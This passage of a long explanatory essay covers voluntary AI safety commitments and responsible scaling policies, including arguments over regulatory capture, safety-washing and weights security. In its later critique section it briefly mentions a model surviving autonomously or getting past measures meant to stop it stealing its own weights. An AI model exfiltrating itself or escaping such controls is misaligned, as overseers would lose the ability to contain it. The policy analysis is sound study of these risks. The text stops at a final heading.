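# Keeping frontier AI developers engaged as a rationale for voluntary safety commitments

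## What developers have been asked to promise, and why their consent matters

Voluntary safety commitments in artificial intelligence (AI) are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and release their models. No law obliges the companies to make or keep them. Much of the effort since 2023 to limit the dangers of the most capable models has rested on such promises. Governments have collected signatures at summits, nonprofit groups have helped companies draft internal policies, and state-funded testers have examined new models with the makers' permission. One argument for this approach is that companies that find a request tolerable will keep cooperating, share information and develop practices that legislators can later write into law. Critics think it gives companies credit for safety on terms the companies have set themselves.

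The promises concern a small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single one of these models can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. The usual examples of frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The frontier moves as models improve. The model-specific promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied only to systems more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

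The word "frontier" became common partly through a 2023 policy argument, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts. Training the most capable models took enormous computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold a year, so a government could regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. But this concentration also gives the few companies that build those models a strong bargaining position. An outsider who wants to examine the world's most advanced model before its release has to ask the one company that has it, and that company can usually refuse.

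### What outsiders cannot get without consent

Suppose a government laboratory wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. Once the model is released, the laboratory can open an account and test it. To test it earlier, it needs pre-deployment access, which means access for outside evaluators before the public gets the model. Early testing matters because the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards. If a tester finds the problem a month after release, millions of people may already be using the model.

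The public version also conceals a good deal. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that block what gets through. A tester who meets only refusals has learned that the safeguards held on that occasion. He has learned much less about what the model could do for somebody who found a way round them. To measure that, he needs a version with the safeguards removed, and normally only the developer can supply one. (The exception is a model whose weights the developer has published. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.)

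Developers are also asked for their own test results, which they may publish in full, in summary or not at all, and for staff time. Staff have to set up the access, explain odd results and tell evaluators which tests the company has already tried. Their time is probably the hardest of these to require by law, because a statute can compel a company to hand over documents more easily than it can compel engineers to be helpful.

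In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does this kind of testing. Shortly before setting it up, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak complained that only the makers of frontier models were testing them, and said that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The institute still depends on those companies for access to their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Ritchie and colleagues that when the time comes for tests, "we give them [access] to our model". The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding regulation of the companies with the most powerful models, but had not passed any by the time Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

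The American position in 2026 is similar. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government would vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the vetting framework and that only a select group of companies would know its details.

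According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, two members of the House introduced a bill on 10 November 2026, the American AI Security Act, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers now give evaluators much of this voluntarily. Under the bill, the agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30.

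The law already covers some of this. The EU's AI Act places mandatory duties on developers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So consent matters less in 2026 than in 2023. Still, a duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident demands much less of a developer than a duty to give outsiders an unreleased model.

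### How a responsible scaling policy works

The best-known kind of voluntary commitment is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards and what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, whether with more computing power or with better methods. Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the separate evaluator METR. The team published its account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023. Other companies have policies of the same type under other names.

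An RSP consists largely of if-then commitments, such as "if a model shows capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place". METR uses biological weapons as an illustration. Someone with enough expertise can probably build a dangerous one today, and everyone else is safer partly because few people have that expertise. A model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail would weaken that protection. A developer with an RSP therefore commits to testing its models for this ability and to putting two safeguards in place if it finds a strong form of it.

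One is a deployment safeguard. The developer must use usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable refusals to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with such a weapon. The other is a security safeguard. The developer must protect the weights well enough to be confident that no malicious actor could steal them. Both are necessary because a thief who copies the weights can run the model on his own machines and train the refusals out of it.

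METR also said what developers should do if a safeguard is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. One that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and stop developing further models with the same ability until its security is good enough. The second requirement is harsher because it stops research as well as sales. It does so because the danger from theft begins as soon as the model exists. A developer that has both safeguards may continue. METR expected the dangerous ability to arrive together with very useful ones, in medical research for instance, and did not want companies to give those up unnecessarily.

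Anthropic (2023) turned the scheme into a series of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed its current model, Claude 2, on level 2, which covers models that might produce some weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with access to search engines and textbooks, or if it can act autonomously to a certain degree. For level 3, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to pause scaling, delay releases, or both, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements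 for them.

Two features of the design matter to later arguments about it. Anthropic ran the tests itself and judged whether the "if" condition had been met, using methods that METR itself called very new. Much of the policy was also still unwritten. Anthropic left level 4 undefined, committed to defining it before training any level 3 model, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

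METR also suggested that developers include an escape clause. If rivals kept scaling dangerously and every other remedy had failed, a company might in some scenarios keep scaling too, provided it said openly that this was no longer safe.

### The main instruments

RSPs belong to individual companies. Governments have meanwhile gathered promises from many companies at once, and the two kinds of commitment have grown up together:

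- July 2023, the White House commitments: seven companies make eight promises on testing, security and public trust, and by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, nine more join within a year.
- September 2023, Anthropic's first RSP: the company ties further scaling to the readiness of its safeguards.
- November 2023, the Bletchley summit in England: the United States, China and others sign a declaration on AI risk, and governments and developers agree to work together on testing models.
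- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: sixteen companies tell the UK government and its South Korean co-host that they will publish safety frameworks, and that in the extreme case they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- September 2026, the White House accord: executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign up to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, in an agreement that the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes as not legally enforceable.

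By Ritchie and colleagues' account, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. About eight months after the first of these frameworks appeared in September 2023, two governments had endorsed, and sixteen companies had accepted, an approach that three companies had written for themselves. Someone who favours the cooperative approach will see this as good practice spreading, while someone who distrusts it will notice that developers wrote the frameworks their own commitments drew on.

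### Two different accusations

That distrust takes two forms, which people often confuse. One is the charge of regulatory capture, which concerns who makes the rules. Capture happens when a regulated industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. The other is the charge of safety-washing, which concerns what the rules achieve. Safety-washing means presenting an activity as a contribution to safety when it reduces risk little or not at all.

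To show regulatory capture, a critic has to look at who drafted a rule, who advised the drafters and whose interest the rule serves. Strictly speaking, a company that writes a policy for itself has captured nobody, since no regulator is involved. The charge is more plausible when the policy becomes the template for a public standard, or when the outsiders who should judge it have helped to write it. For example, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" on its first RSP. The acknowledgement alone doesn't establish whether this was a healthy exchange of expertise or the start of a dependence.

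Showing that a pledge is safety-washing requires checking what the company did differently because of it. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can "give the illusion that the company is taking significant action" when nothing has changed. The eighth White House commitment seems to fit this description, since companies promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as climate change and cancer. A company could mostly keep that promise by carrying on with its business, although it would be unfair to judge the other seven commitments by this one.

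Who wrote a commitment does not determine how demanding it is. Anthropic wrote the level 3 requirements for itself, yet it expected them to be "difficult, binding constraints" that would take substantial effort and investment to meet. If that was right, the requirements had some force even though a developer wrote them. Officials with no ties to industry could also draft a pledge so vague that every signatory already complies.

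### Where the two sides part

Both accusations stem from a disagreement about whether those who make a safety demand should base it on what companies will accept or on what the risk requires.

The two standards sometimes coincide, but they could differ on the theft of weights. A careful analysis might call for protection against the intelligence service of a major power, while every developer refuses because the expense would make it fall behind its competitors. Someone who starts from what developers will accept would ask for protection against criminals and terrorists, get it, and return later for more. If they started from the risk instead, they would still ask for the full standard, say publicly that models held under anything weaker are unsafe, and take the refusal to a legislature.

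Whether modest or stricter promises do more good depends largely on what developers will accept, why they accept it, and whether they keep their word under commercial pressure. If they agree only to what they would have done anyway, the cooperative approach achieves very little. If they agree because they expect binding rules to follow should they fail to act, a more credible threat of legislation might secure a stricter promise. A modest promise that developers keep when it hurts their business does more good than an ambitious one they abandon.

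Much of the case for asking less of developers rests on the fear that they would otherwise leave. Ritchie and colleagues think this fear may help explain why the Labour government was slow to legislate, and they note that companies might leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply with rules they do not already meet. A company can also disengage without leaving the country, by no longer answering evaluators' requests.

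In July 2023 the White House called its voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. The September 2026 accord is more tentative: over time, "it may make sense" to turn its steps into laws or regulations, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

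## The case for asking what developers will accept

METR, like the White House, described voluntary promises as a first step. It wrote in 2023 that it had designed RSPs as something safety-minded developers could do on their own, and that it did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks adequately. A month later, after some readers worried that it would seem to be offering RSPs in place of regulation, it reworded the passage to say that this was not its intent. The original case for asking what developers will accept was therefore that such requests do more good than the available alternatives, not that they are enough.

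A few well-connected people built this case. METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, and Holden Karnofsky with help on framing and language. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time, with its RSP as his main focus. These ties don't refute his arguments, but some of those arguments depend on how much a developer can bear, and outsiders largely have to take an insider's word on that.

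### A condition that both camps can accept

People disagree about when AI will become catastrophically dangerous, or whether it ever will. METR wanted a policy people could support without settling this question. Some would like a moratorium on AI development, while others think it is too early to worry and that developers must build more advanced systems to understand the threat at all. An if-then commitment gives each side roughly what it wants if that side turns out to be right about the facts. METR allowed for an indefinite pause if models gained abilities, such as automating AI research, for which adequate safeguards might require major scientific advances.

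Karnofsky made the same point in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer. People who think a dangerous ability is imminent can expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off can expect it to require little more than some tests. Both groups therefore have a reason to sign.

In 2023 he had divided the sceptics more finely. Some found the risks far-fetched. Others thought that safety research would keep up, partly because it works better on advanced systems. Still others thought the risks were small enough that America's lead over other countries mattered more. None of these people would support a call for an immediate pause, but they might support a pause under stated conditions. Once they accept that some conditions would justify a pause, advocates can argue for better ones.

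All this works only, as METR itself said, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Both camps also have to interpret the results in the same way, and here experience has been discouraging. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. Anthropic had by then spent more than nine months in that position over biological and chemical weapons, despite running a large randomised trial. In the grey zone, the worried camp will think the condition has been met and the sceptics will think it hasn't, so they are back to their original disagreement.

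Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that the broad coalition had never formed. He said there has been less support for conditional rules than for direct ones, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model, which require no elaborate tests. This is one participant's impression, and he expected others to dispute the history. His objection is still relevant, because the argument from breadth is a prediction about who will sign.

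### Practice before there is a law

Companies can move faster than legislatures, and someone has to find out which safety practices work. METR hoped that within a few months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong responsible scaling policy (RSP). Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned from following them. Eventually, regulators would be able to start from tested procedures and hire experienced people.

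Testing models for weapons-related abilities illustrates why practice matters. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the ideal experiment for finding out whether a model could stand in for an expert adviser to someone building a biological weapon. It would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, and the cheaper ones measure the danger less directly. Testers can replace the weapon with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps novices most need help. Or they can ask the model biology questions, as most do, and treat poor answers as evidence that it would make a poor adviser.

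A legislator drafting a statute in 2023 would have had little basis for choosing between these tests, whereas a company with a launch date has to choose and learns from a wrong choice. Karnofsky thought that year that the best regulation would be very hard to design, so someone should make a first attempt and improve on it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared this approach to the way companies release AI products early and then revise them. He thought that developing risk management the same way might be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough.

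For this to work, companies need enough time to learn from their policies and revise them before the first dangerous model arrives. Legislators also have to adopt what companies have learned and go beyond it. METR assumed they would, writing that outsiders would "likely seek higher safety standards than developers have imposed on themselves". By 2026, Karnofsky thought lawmakers had adopted only the requirement to have such a policy and had come nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses.

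His explanation is that, in the present political climate, a law can much more easily require what developers already do than what no one yet does. Officials, he found, care a great deal about what is feasible without holding the industry back. If he is right, voluntary practice makes laws easier to pass. But officials would also see a safeguard that no company has adopted as infeasible, so a modest set of voluntary practices could become the upper limit of what the law requires.

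### A floor, or the best on offer

Karnofsky also thought voluntary policies would be useful whether political will to reduce AI risk became strong or stayed weak. He hoped legislators would treat the companies' practices as a minimum and build on them if it became strong, but thought those practices might be the best anyone could get if it didn't.

This reasoning is attractive because it seems to require no political forecast, but it holds only if the voluntary policies don't themselves change the politics. If legislators see the companies' policies and conclude that the problem is being handled, the policies have made the good outcome less likely.

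Suppose, using made-up numbers, that strong regulation would reduce risk by 10 units, that voluntary policies alone would reduce it by 1, and that without any voluntary policies the chance of strong regulation is 30 per cent. Voluntary policies then do good on balance as long as they don't push that chance below about 22 per cent, a drop of about eight points. The acceptable drop is bigger if voluntary policies are worth more or if strong regulation was less likely to begin with.

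Christiano saw that the case depended on this. He believed that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely, because they inform officials about existing practice and lend legitimacy to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. He said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely. He based his belief on an impression, from talking to people who knew more about policy, that they broadly agreed, and on having mostly seen voluntary RSPs proposed where the likely alternative was less action. This is thin support for such an important premise, and Christiano acknowledged that he was not an expert in the area.

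Karnofsky acknowledged the same danger in 2023, writing that governments might hold back from regulating or simply write the companies' policies into law. He proposed that advocates say openly that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Both men did say this, but a minister who has just announced commitments signed by sixteen companies may not repeat it.

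### Embarrassment as a tool

A public target can also change the company that sets it, an effect Karnofsky calls a "forcing function". He hopes that a company that has declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard will work hard to get the safeguard ready. The target can have this effect even if the company could break its word, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

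Part of the effect comes from planning, because managers who expect a dangerous ability in two years can work backwards to the staff and money they need now. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team and several others had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the level 3 requirements in time. If powerful models can't launch without strong safeguards, developers also have a reason to compete on safeguards, in what the primer calls a "race to the top".

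Stopping a model from helping with biological weapons requires work from people in different departments, most of whom have other priorities. Engineers have to build filters into the live product and keep their running costs low. Somebody has to answer customers whose harmless requests the filters block, and other companies that host the model have to run the same filters. When the leadership has publicly announced a goal, anyone who endangers it meets resistance. Karnofsky credits this pressure with protections that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved, though he is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

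Karnofsky acknowledges that RSPs get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. He expects a company that signed mainly to look good to change very little, and to drop the commitment when it becomes a burden. Embarrassment therefore works best on developers that already take their commitments seriously. For the others, he relies on outsiders to compare what companies publish about their risks and press the laggards to catch up. How hard they press depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

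### Access, allies and goodwill

Anyone who wants access to unreleased models, test results and engineers' time has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that control them. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022), before any company had an RSP. He began by noting how odd it was that people who build powerful AI and people who fear it belonged to the same social world. Readers kept asking him why safety advocates didn't fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies.

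Alexander answered that safety advocates had a good deal to lose. The leading companies liked AI safety, so they funded their safety teams well and gave them the latest models. That support might stop if advocates started fighting the companies. Safety research also recruits from among AI researchers, who generally like AI research and could come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Advocates also had joint work with the companies to protect. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening.

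He added that a shaming campaign does the most harm to the companies most capable of shame, which he judged to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, years he said he had made up. He was willing to let the big companies help write rules that shut out smaller rivals, provided the rules also made the big companies go slowly. He called this regulatory capture and disliked it, but he found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

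Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She objected to the idea that safety advocates who push for slower progress are "defecting" against their friends in the companies. She argued that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and noted that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. Asking such people to be careful, in her view, is a way of cooperating with them. She also found the supposed bargain lopsided, since it required safety advocates to stay quiet about what they wanted while the companies went ahead.

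Advocates might still suffer for speaking up. In that case, Grace wrote, the honest description is "we might get punished", not a duty of loyalty. Her correction matters because it replaces a moral claim with a prediction. Companies may or may not retaliate by cutting off access, and the harm to advocates would depend on what that access gave them.

She also asked who "we" were supposed to be. Even if the safety community had to protect its friendships, most people don't belong to it, and some of them could press for slower progress. This suggests a division of labour in which a group that tests unreleased models may prudently keep its requests modest to protect its access, while a trade union or a parliamentary committee, with no such access to lose, can ask for whatever it thinks right.

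Grace also doubted that slowing careful developers simply lets careless ones win. In her model, two rivals divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each rival's safety work also protects the other. In one version, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a developer that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. The developer should still choose safety, because doing so brings the rival halfway to a safe system, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the developer's safety research, which a careless company might not do. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that the right speed is much less obvious than talk of a race implies.

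The friendship may not have been entirely strategic. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a short reply to Alexander, traces it to a shared belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is the best tool for reaching it. The two sides mostly disagree about how hard it will be to make such systems safe. If that is right, some advocates would stay close to the companies even if they gained nothing from it, which is a reason to check their estimates of what the closeness achieves.

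Preserving developers' goodwill also discourages criticism, an effect that is hard to see because the criticism goes unsaid. In *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, the writer recalls voting down a critical post, probably from fear that the safety community would alienate OpenAI, and is now horrified by this. One anecdote can't show how common such self-censorship was. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a related problem: for years the field focused on closed-door talks with executives and policymakers, for "what seemed like good strategic reasons", and left the public out. Advocates who later need voters to support a law will find that few of them have heard the argument.

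### The most safety per unit of "business pain"

By 2026 Karnofsky had summed up the cooperative approach in the principle that advocates should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks weighing them leads to less risk in the end, because demands that burden businesses heavily for a modest benefit do damage in three ways.

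Requirements of little value divert effort from better work. The people who carry out a responsible scaling policy (RSP) are often the most safety-minded in the company, and their time is limited. Karnofsky worries, for example, that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect duller kinds of security.

When the staff who implement a rule think it is unreasonable, they look for the easiest way to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. And if finding a model dangerous would oblige the company to stop work, everyone involved in the risk assessment has a motive not to reach that conclusion. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

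Finally, they provoke a backlash against RSPs and then against safety work in general. He presents this more as a fear than as an observation. He describes the other two effects partly from experience, but no outsider has measured any of the three.

The principle makes most sense to someone who thinks that small improvements count. Karnofsky does, and he rejects the view that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. Someone who holds that view will care little about small reductions in risk, however easily a company can achieve them. The principle also reflects present politics. Karnofsky says that things might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required.

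The argument is also incomplete, because ranking requests by harm prevented per unit of pain doesn't determine where to stop. If one safeguard prevents ten units of harm for two units of pain and another prevents twelve for twelve, the company should start with the first. Whether it should add the second depends on how much total pain it ought to bear. Part of that pain also depends on what rivals do. A safeguard that delays one company by three months hurts it because its rivals don't wait, and a law that delayed them all would hurt each of them less for the same safety.

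### Starting there, or stopping there

In 2023, METR, Christiano and Karnofsky all argued that advocates should start with what developers will accept. That is a much weaker claim than saying advocates should ask for no more, and all three wanted more than the companies were offering.

Christiano thought very good, well-implemented RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. He thought this would still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" if they caused a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. In his view, the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer, and a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult, and didn't want it to be the only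 option. He praised Anthropic's policy but wanted effective independent oversight of changes to it, whereas the company required only publication and its board's approval.

Karnofsky wanted a pause more plainly. If everyone had shared his views in 2023, he wrote, there would have been a global halt, backed by regulation, to work on more capable general AI and the hardware for it. He hesitated because advocates might get only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a ban might cover large training runs but not other improvements. Cautious developers might drop out while careless ones carried on. He still thought he would probably welcome an American moratorium on training runs larger than existing ones, even if enforcement was weak at first. He supported RSPs as a compromise with people who held other views, and thought it was wrong to oppose a real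 improvement because others might mistakenly think it was enough.

The stronger claim has fewer defenders. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, comes close to it. He predicted that an attempt to slow AI research through regulation would fail and lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Alexander leaned the same way on public campaigns against the companies, but he was open to regulation, especially if the companies could be persuaded to support it.

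By 2026 Karnofsky held the stronger claim about unilateral pauses. He thinks nobody should ask a developer to commit in advance to pausing while its rivals continue, and he says such pauses were never a core goal of RSPs. He still holds the weaker claim about law. He is disappointed that there is so little interest in regulation he would consider sufficient, and he wants RSPs to keep recommending industry-wide safety standards that no single company will promise to meet alone. He wrote that regulators would be right if they reacted to Anthropic's revised policy by concluding that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

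## The case that demands should follow the risk, and the charge of safety-washing

Critics of this approach want advocates to decide first how much danger the public should have to tolerate, then work out which safeguards would keep the danger from AI below that level, and ask for those safeguards whether or not any developer agrees. Simeon Campos made this case at length in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He had spent about ten months working on European and international AI standards with risk managers from industries such as cars and medical devices, and several months studying nuclear safety. He thought METR and Anthropic had produced a weak version of the risk management those industries already used.

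### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

Campos wrote that most dangerous industries follow roughly the same steps. An organisation first states how much risk it is willing to run, in likelihood and severity. For AI, the limit might be a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity. The organisation then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, and compares the estimates with the limit. If a risk is too high, it changes the system or narrows its use, then estimates again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable. Afterwards it watches for anything it missed and tells the people exposed how much risk they bear.

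The American nuclear regulator, for example, expects a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for no more than once in 100,000 years, and the best plants now running achieve about once in a million, according to figures Campos quotes. Engineers started making such estimates in the 1970s, when there had been too few accidents to calculate a rate by counting them. Campos argued that making these estimates makes an industry more careful, even when the first ones are poor.

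The theft of a model's weights illustrates what this would change for AI. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a foreign state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, stolen weights have a 10 per cent chance of leaking further, and a leak has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk from this route is then one in 1,000. If the public should tolerate only one in 10,000, the developer has to cut one of those figures tenfold. It could, for instance, give its security team the target of reducing the chance of theft to 2 per cent, a figure derived from the risk of catastrophe.

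Anthropic's level 3 standard, under which states could steal the model weights only at significant expense, was not derived this way. Campos believed it left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal them, and said he knew of no supporter of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) who denied this. As he understood it, the hope was that the thieves would keep the weights safe and not do too much harm with them.

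In established risk management, whoever creates a danger must show that the risk is acceptable, and a company that cannot say how risky its model is has not done so. Campos therefore gave tests for dangerous abilities a smaller role than METR did. He would use them to check that an earlier risk assessment still holds, and he objected to using them in its place.

But nobody understands AI models as well as engineers understand reactors. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that developers may well end up where "all we can make is an educated guess about the level of risk". Campos would treat that as a reason to stop, while Karnofsky treats it as a reason to avoid promises whose conditions nobody can apply. Yet if governments were willing to enforce it, Karnofsky would recommend a system like American drug regulation, requiring each developer to make a case that its risks are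 low. That would put the burden of proof on developers, as Campos wanted, but without a number and only under a law that bound every company.

### What Campos found missing

RSPs described risk in words rather than probabilities. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, or get past simple measures meant to stop it stealing its own weights. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand, and he found the two higher figures alarming. Vague wording also protects a company after a disaster it called "unlikely", because outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

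Campos had the same complaint about METR's threshold for biological weapons. METR proposed to treat a model as dangerous if it could make most people with a life sciences degree about as capable of developing such a weapon as specialists with doctorates are now. The danger might still be intolerable if the model could do this for only a tenth of those graduates, and he argued that there is no way to tell without a stated limit on the risk.

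RSPs also lacked a procedure for finding dangers that nobody had listed, such as those that arise when several abilities combine. Campos noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident was possible. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the yearly chance that a level 3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1 per cent and as high as 5. An informal poll of a critic's acquaintances is weak evidence, but it does show that some informed people thought a company could comply fully with its policy and still run a risk that no nuclear regulator would consider accepting.

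Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, offered a partial answer in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He expected most dangerous abilities to rise together as models improve, so a test for any one of them would warn of the rest. He added that researchers can check whether this is so and change course if it isn't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less comfortable with the assumption of steady progress. In his 2023 analysis, he pointed out that Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model jumped past the margin, he argued, the company should conclude that its whole theory of how abilities grow was wrong, rather than just test a little more often.

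Campos was harshest about the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He wrote that every developer can present itself as the responsible one that must keep up with worse rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they have to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say that open models prevent a concentration of power. METR's version required a company to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the clause. Campos replied that if a state was so inattentive that it needed a company to play the white knight, it was unlikely to deter a company from invoking the clause. Mowshowitz proposed leaving the clause out. He argued that if a company ever has to race ahead unsafely, it should openly break its policy and accept the consequences.

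A voluntary policy could include numbers and a systematic search, so their absence from responsible scaling policies is a drafting flaw. Leaving out the escape clause achieves less than it seems to, because a company that can rewrite its policy can still escape its commitments.

### Remedies that cost little

Campos thought METR's work on thresholds and Anthropic's list of precautions would be useful inside a proper risk management system. In the meantime, he proposed that companies rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He wanted each document to state at the start that the company adopted it alone, in the middle of a race, that the company cannot show the measures are sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The company should publish alongside it the policies it does think sufficient. It could also promise to follow those policies if every other large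 developer did the same under reliable enforcement, with government permission where competition law would otherwise forbid such an agreement.

Finally, an independent body should choose forecasters and specialists in risk management and AI to estimate the dangers of a level 3 system. They would estimate, for example, the yearly chance that China, Russia or North Korea would steal it, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the level 4 tests gave a warning. They would publish their method and most of their results.

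None of these requests would delay a model by even a day, and the first three would require only a few honest paragraphs. They should have appealed to anyone seeking the most safety per unit of "business pain." Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps its name, but it does contain something like the companion document, in a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky says these are meant to be what the company could tell governments to enforce if political will suddenly rose.

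### What the name presumes

Campos and others thought the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" was itself a form of safety-washing. Oliver Habryka, in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted in 2023, said it implies three things he did not believe: that the speed of scaling matters most for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep going by default. Campos suggested that if level 3 systems carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, an accurate name would be "catastrophic scaling".

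Mowshowitz thought the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) described the wrong activity. In his view, Anthropic had a fairly good plan for deciding when to give people access to a model, but no developer had a responsible plan for deciding which models to train. He preferred "responsible deployment policy" and would also have accepted "conditional pause commitments". He also endorsed a smaller edit from Habryka. METR had defined an RSP as specifying what level of ability a developer "is prepared to handle safely", and Habryka wanted the definition to say that the developer claims to be prepared.

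The dispute over words reflects a disagreement about whether developers should scale or wait by default. Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have been less worried if developers said they would not scale further unless they really needed to, and listed what would count as a need. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) instead lists the conditions for stopping. A company might train the same models under either arrangement, but in unclear cases it would have to wait under Soares's rule and could continue under an RSP.

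Hubinger thought the difference between an RSP and a pause was smaller than it looked. Anyone who advocates a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask developers to write that condition into their policies. Those who want a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that are practically impossible to meet. This answers critics who want better conditions, but not Soares, who wants the company to show a need before it trains the next model, a requirement that no list of dangerous abilities includes.

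Christiano, as quoted by Mowshowitz, conceded that the name might be wrong but said that the substance was what mattered. The charge is specific to RSPs, and a company could address it quickly by renaming its policy.

### A company that judges itself

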